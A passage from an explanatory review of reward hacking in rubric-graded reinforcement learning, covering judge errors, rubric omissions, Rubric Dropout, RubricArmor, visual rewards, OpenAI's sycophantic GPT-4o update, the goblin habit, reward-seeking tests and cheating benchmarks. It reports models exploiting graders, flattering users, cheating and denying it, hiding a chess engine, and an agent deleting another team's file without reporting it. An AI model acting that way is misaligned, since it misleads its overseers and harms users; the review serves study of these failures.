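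Quality also fell, as measured by HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced almost the same rise in rejected credits, so small model size does not explain the rise.

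Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as giving a price but no photograph. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

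Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may actually be errors by the panel, since the judge was about as accurate as the panel members in a separate comparison with human experts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by building known biases into a judge, so they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases.

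The Scale AI study found another warning sign, which a developer could use without a panel. The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores did not provide this warning, because they kept rising almost to the end of training.

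### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, the researchers compared medical answers from the model before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

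The panel also scored the answers without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall quality fell in all four runs. With the weak judge, it dropped by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it dropped by 0.95 and 0.31. (These four figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which is why the medical one differs slightly from the table.) Switching to the stronger judge avoided more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining loss comes from both omissions and the strong judge's own errors.

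The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. In a sample of 500 medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This fits the theory that qualities missing from a proxy decline when they compete with the rewarded ones.

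The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with more weight on faults. Each setting had one training run, and no people judged the answers. In the comparison without a rubric, the judges still had written instructions to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, which works against long answers. On HealthBench questions the overall score fell by only 0.24, so the size of the loss also depends on the questions.

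Even so, the result supports the most serious objection to rubrics, that they don't protect qualities nobody has written down. A rubric's author who lists what a good shop should contain still can't anticipate every way a shop might be bad. A more accurate judge doesn't solve this, because it applies the same incomplete list.

### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed leaving a random subset of criteria out of the reward each time, but always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

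Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random, adds more noise to gains that depend on one criterion than to gains spread across several, and this may slow the learning of shortcuts. Suppose two mug shops each lead their group by four points, one through a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other through four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by two points on average, but the first shop's lead is always 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and have not shown that it causes the improvement.

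The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded answers to new questions, using rubrics from outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table shows Claude's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

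| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria hidden. The peak without dropout was 67.5, well above either late average with dropout, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more. Dropout is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

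In medicine, the researchers also tried hiding 60% of the criteria. This gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed lowered the score to 27.0. Dropout kept its advantage when training ran for two full passes through the data, so dropout does more than delay the same decline by a few hundred steps.

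Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can still reward a shortcut while the other is hidden. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single runs, and the one setting that was repeated gave quite different scores. With half of the criteria hidden, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, the second no better than training without dropout. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance than the gains of one to three points elsewhere.

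### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout cannot add missing criteria. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that looks for them before training begins. An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but contains a serious defect. One judge confirms that the answer receives full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.

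A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model judges that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the repair adds a check for the continent. For the mug shop, an attack with pale grey text could lead to a criterion about legibility.

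The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer in each pair was known to be better. Grading with RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt and 73.97% for those from the best competing method.

Writing an answer and deliberately putting a defect in it both contributed to the attack's effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

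Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. On one model, a competing method won slightly more often before the adjustment for length, but RubricArmor led 33.64% to 31.89% after it. This is encouraging because longer answers are a common form of rubric hacking.

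This evidence is still indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not track whether a stronger judge's scores fell as the reward rose, which is how the Scale AI study and the dropout experiments detected hacking. The attacker may also miss shortcuts that a model would find over thousands of training attempts. If the judge that confirms defects makes mistakes, those can end up in the repaired rubric.

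### Rubrics for images and web pages

For images, rubrics have worked well on qualities that a judge can check against the prompt. Feng and colleagues used rubrics to raise a 3.8-billion-parameter image generator's score from 0.762 to 0.847 on a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions, compared with 0.809 for the best of six other rewards. These results are little evidence of how well rubrics work for beauty. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a rubric to check whether an image matches its prompt, but leaves aesthetics and naturalness to separate learned rewards.

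In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also put style into the rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write vector drawings, rewarding it on six criteria for each prompt that covered meaning, visual quality and style. In a blind comparison on 150 prompts, people preferred the trained model's drawing 122 times and the starting model's 14 times. Training instead on a mix of image-text similarity, aesthetic and preference scores produced icons full of dense, overlapping strokes. These icons' aesthetic score rose, but their score on a separate general rubric fell below the starting model's.

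A stricter rubric, which dropped the style criteria and put more emphasis on structure, made the drawings worse. The model began to write the prompt's words into its pictures, an exploit that also appeared in earlier work on vector graphics, even though one criterion penalised such text with a weight of −2. The general rubric score was 0.536, compared with 0.693 for the original version. A penalty for a known fault may therefore fail if the shortcut raises the score on other criteria by more than the penalty subtracts.

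The closest test for websites is from Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to build and revise landing pages, using a reward that combined working builds, measurements such as text contrast, a rubric and comparisons between attempts. Before a part of the rubric could count, it had to pass four tests:

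- It agreed with expert designers on at least 85% of the pairs it could clearly separate.
- Its score fell when someone planted a relevant defect and recovered after a repair, in at least 90% of cases.
- It preferred a page built to exploit it over a page that experts preferred in at most 20% of cases.
- It gave the same verdict at least 90% of the time when the researchers repeated the check.

Six of the ten design dimensions passed, and writing, persuasiveness and craft failed. The tenth, whether a page followed a chosen artistic direction, had too few expert comparisons to test. These results match TASTE's finding that designers agree more about what they can check against a brief than about colour harmony.

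On unfamiliar kinds of task, experts preferred the trained model's pages to the starting model's in 60% of 400 comparisons. The rubric was only one part of the reward, so its share of the improvement is unknown. The pages' distinctiveness score, which the reward left out, fell from 0.47 to 0.454. The drop is small, but it shows a trade-off, because excluding unreliable criteria reduces the judge's errors but leaves more qualities unprotected. Choubey and colleagues suspend a type of training task for human review if the judges' reward rises while scores from experts or a held-out judge stay flat.

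Verifier errors should carry over from text to visual design, because a vision judge also has to interpret compound and loosely worded criteria, and it can misread the image. Omissions in the rubric should carry over too. A rubric that rewards testimonials, a newsletter form and a section on craftsmanship could produce a crowded online shop, much as the medical rubrics produced long answers.

The overall loss of quality in the medical answers may not carry over to visual design. People preferred the drawings and landing pages from the rubric-trained models to those from the starting models, whereas the Scale AI panel preferred the medical answers from before training. The vector-drawing model had more room to improve, and its rubric covered visual quality directly. Neither visual study compared a weak training judge with a strong one, so they don't show how much a stronger judge would protect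 design quality.

Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor are also untested on visual work. Dropout may have fewer criteria to hide there, because the vector-drawing rubrics had six criteria, while the medical training rubrics averaged about 30. With the five-item shop rubric and a minimum of three criteria left visible, it could hide only two at a time. RubricArmor's attacker would have to build complete websites, and its judges would have to click through them to confirm a defect such as a basket that loses its contents.

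## What has been observed in released models

People use released models for real work, and most have had far more training than the small models in laboratory studies. Their faults are therefore closer to what a customer of a website builder would see, but the causes are harder to establish. In the rubric experiments, researchers could train the same model twice with different judges and compare the results. A company that releases a new model may have changed its data, size and rewards at once, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model without one of those rewards to see what difference it made. The most useful evidence comes from developers who publish part of a reward or investigate one of their own mistakes.

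### What developers have published about visual rewards

*GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu AI's report on its model of that name, describes a reward for presentation slides written as web pages. The reward works at three levels:

- Rules for the code cover positions, spacing, colours and fonts, and detect invented or duplicate images.
- Measurements of the rendered slide cover the size and position of each element.
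- Checks on the slide's appearance look for faults such as abnormal empty space.

During training, Zhipu's model cut off content that was too long for a slide and manipulated the spacing to satisfy the measurements. Zhipu changed its rendering program to close these loopholes. Pan and colleagues' slide model also hid overflowing content, so this exploit also occurs outside small research projects.

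The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. People preferred GLM-5's slides to those of the older GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons overall, 65% on visual appearance, 60% on content and 57.5% on layout. The two models differ in much more than their slide training, so these win rates do not measure what the reward added. All four are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 comparisons. If the test was that small, the lead on layout, which the reward measured most directly, could easily be due to chance.

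A developer can also use a visual judge to choose training examples. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for a web-development model. A program opens each sample page in a browser, and a vision model checks a screenshot against a list covering layout, completeness and quality. The browser then carries out actions on the page, and the vision model compares screenshots from before and after. The web-development model learns from the examples that pass.

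Filtering still passes on the judge's biases. Suppose half of the sample pages have very large headings, and the judge accepts 80% of those but only 40% of the rest. Two thirds of the accepted pages will then have large headings. A single round of filtering applies this bias once, while reinforcement learning can apply it at every step.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) studies rewards for front-end work, though it does not describe how any particular release was trained. It reports that models could produce longer output to exploit judges that never operate the page. A judge that used the page in a live browser resisted this.

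The Qwen Team assesses rewards by whether they are cheap enough for training, close to what users want, and hard to exploit. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what users want. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on the other two criteria but are expensive. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the judge. Gao and colleagues' simulations also support refreshing the reward during training.

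The team's own results for ordinary programming tasks are more encouraging. On three benchmarks, filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the model's actions cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the monitor detects forbidden actions, such as looking up the published solution. It would not catch a model that uses large headings because a judge overrates them, since large headings are not forbidden.

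### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

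OpenAI combines many reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes once feedback has more than a third of the weight, although neither signal has become less accurate.

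Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users responded positively. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The A/B test was not independent of the reward, because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. The WebGen-R1 study had a similar weakness, because GPT-4o supplied the visual reward and also graded the final websites. Testing on real people has the same problem if they give the same quick reaction that training has already maximised. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

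The feedback signal may not have been the main cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Users can approve a website just as hastily. The owner of the mug shop might press thumbs-up after seeing the front page and discover a week later that customers cannot check out. Public voting sites such as WebDev Arena have the same limitation if voters choose before trying the main functions. If a developer trained a model on such votes, the model could rank higher on the voting site partly because its websites make better first impressions.

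OpenAI now says it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy. A developer of a website model could similarly let experienced designers delay a release when scores have risen but the pages seem worse.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another fault, frequent mentions of goblins and similar creatures, to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used such creatures in metaphors even more often.

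The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all such mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

The investigators then compared answers to the same training task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This was unintended, and it happened because the reward favoured playful language and creature metaphors were an easy way to make an answer playful.

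OpenAI applied this reward in training only when the prompt specified the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in those answers, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. It attributes the spread to a loop in which the reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers become training examples, and later training reinforces the habit by imitation.

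OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found what caused the overuse of creature words. It used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove a habit that has already entered the training data.

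This is stronger evidence than the sycophancy account because OpenAI examined the reward's scores directly and tracked the habit during training. However, the audit compared existing answers, which might have differed in other ways. For example, an answer that mentioned a goblin was probably more playful throughout.

### Why generated websites might look alike

Recurring fonts, gradients and layouts in generated websites could have the same kind of cause. A visual judge might overrate a certain gradient, and training would then make it more common. But a model might also use that gradient because many websites in its original training data did, in which case changing the reward would not remove the cause.

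A developer could separate these explanations much as OpenAI did. If imitation is responsible, the gradient should already be common before reinforcement learning. If the reward is responsible, the gradient should become more common during reinforcement learning, and the judge should score a page with the gradient higher than an otherwise identical page without it. Someone outside the company can count gradients in finished websites but usually has no access to the earlier versions of the model or the reward.

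The two causes can also reinforce each other. Zhipu used its slide rewards to select examples for further training, which could spread a rewarded habit by imitation, as happened with the goblins. It also required the selected examples to vary in content, which may limit the effect. WebGen-R1 was trained to imitate 600 websites from GPT-4.1 before receiving any visual reward, so it could have picked up any layouts that GPT-4.1 tends to produce.

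Some sameness is intentional. According to *GLM-5*, the rules for slide code restrict the model to designs that favour clarity, harmony and readability. Such rules can prevent ugly slides, but they also exclude unusual designs that a good designer might choose.

Laboratory results make the reward explanation plausible. When Pan and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their slide model fell back on a few templates, and Choubey and colleagues measured a small loss of distinctiveness in landing pages. Neither result identifies the cause of a style in a released model, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the style comes from a biased judge, the judge needs correcting, but if the model learned it by imitation, training needs more varied examples or a reward for variety.

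### Whether models aim at the grader

A model can learn a rewarded habit without any concept of a grader, as probably happened with goblins. It might also form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

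The researchers took two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

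If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because a model that had read only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

In a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, the gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed close to zero in comparisons that did not involve a grader. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or completing the task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it needed that tool to finish the task.

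OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, but the study also includes two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, along with copies that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On list comprehensions, gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points without that training and 86 with it. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had also learned to hack less strongly. So a released model can have some of this tendency, although the 33-point gap comes from a single feature of coding style.

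Choosing between two kinds of loop resembles a design decision, since both can be correct and they differ in style. But a program can easily count which kind a model uses, and the study included no websites or visual judges. To extend the study to design, researchers could write documents in which graders favour one typeface and users favour another.

Reward-seeking would make held-out judges a less reliable safeguard, because a model that tailors its outputs to whichever grader it expects could do well with both the training judge and the held-out one. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, whose monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can be aware of a grader without acting on the grader's preferences.

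### Whether newer models cheat less

According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five leading models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. All five could have cheated even if each model does so rarely. A model with a 1% chance of cheating in each run, independent of the other runs, has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

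For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores from the tracker's launch in December.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
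| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact rates are uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If a model always cheats in one scenario, its average rises by four points. The large differences are more reliable than the order of the leading models. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

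The benchmark counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The freed space was a proxy for a useful clean-up, and a tester can establish that the agent deleted the wrong file. It is much harder to tell when changes to a shop's appearance have stopped improving it and started exploiting a judge's taste. A low score on such scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned to please visual judges.

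Even when a rule seems clear, whether a model appears to cheat can depend on the wording. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the table, had to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in one of ten games and lost the other nine.

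Hoang argues that the model may have misread an implicit rule, since developers train such models to use tools, and that a fair test should distinguish this from knowingly breaking a rule. Brendan Long, replying to the post, objects that people who rely on a model need to know beforehand that it will do what they intended, and cannot try every wording first. His objection applies especially to design, because a brief for a calm mug shop leaves far more unsaid than the rules of that chess test. If a customer's basket is empty at the checkout, the customer has the same problem whether the model misunderstood the brief or exploited its reward.
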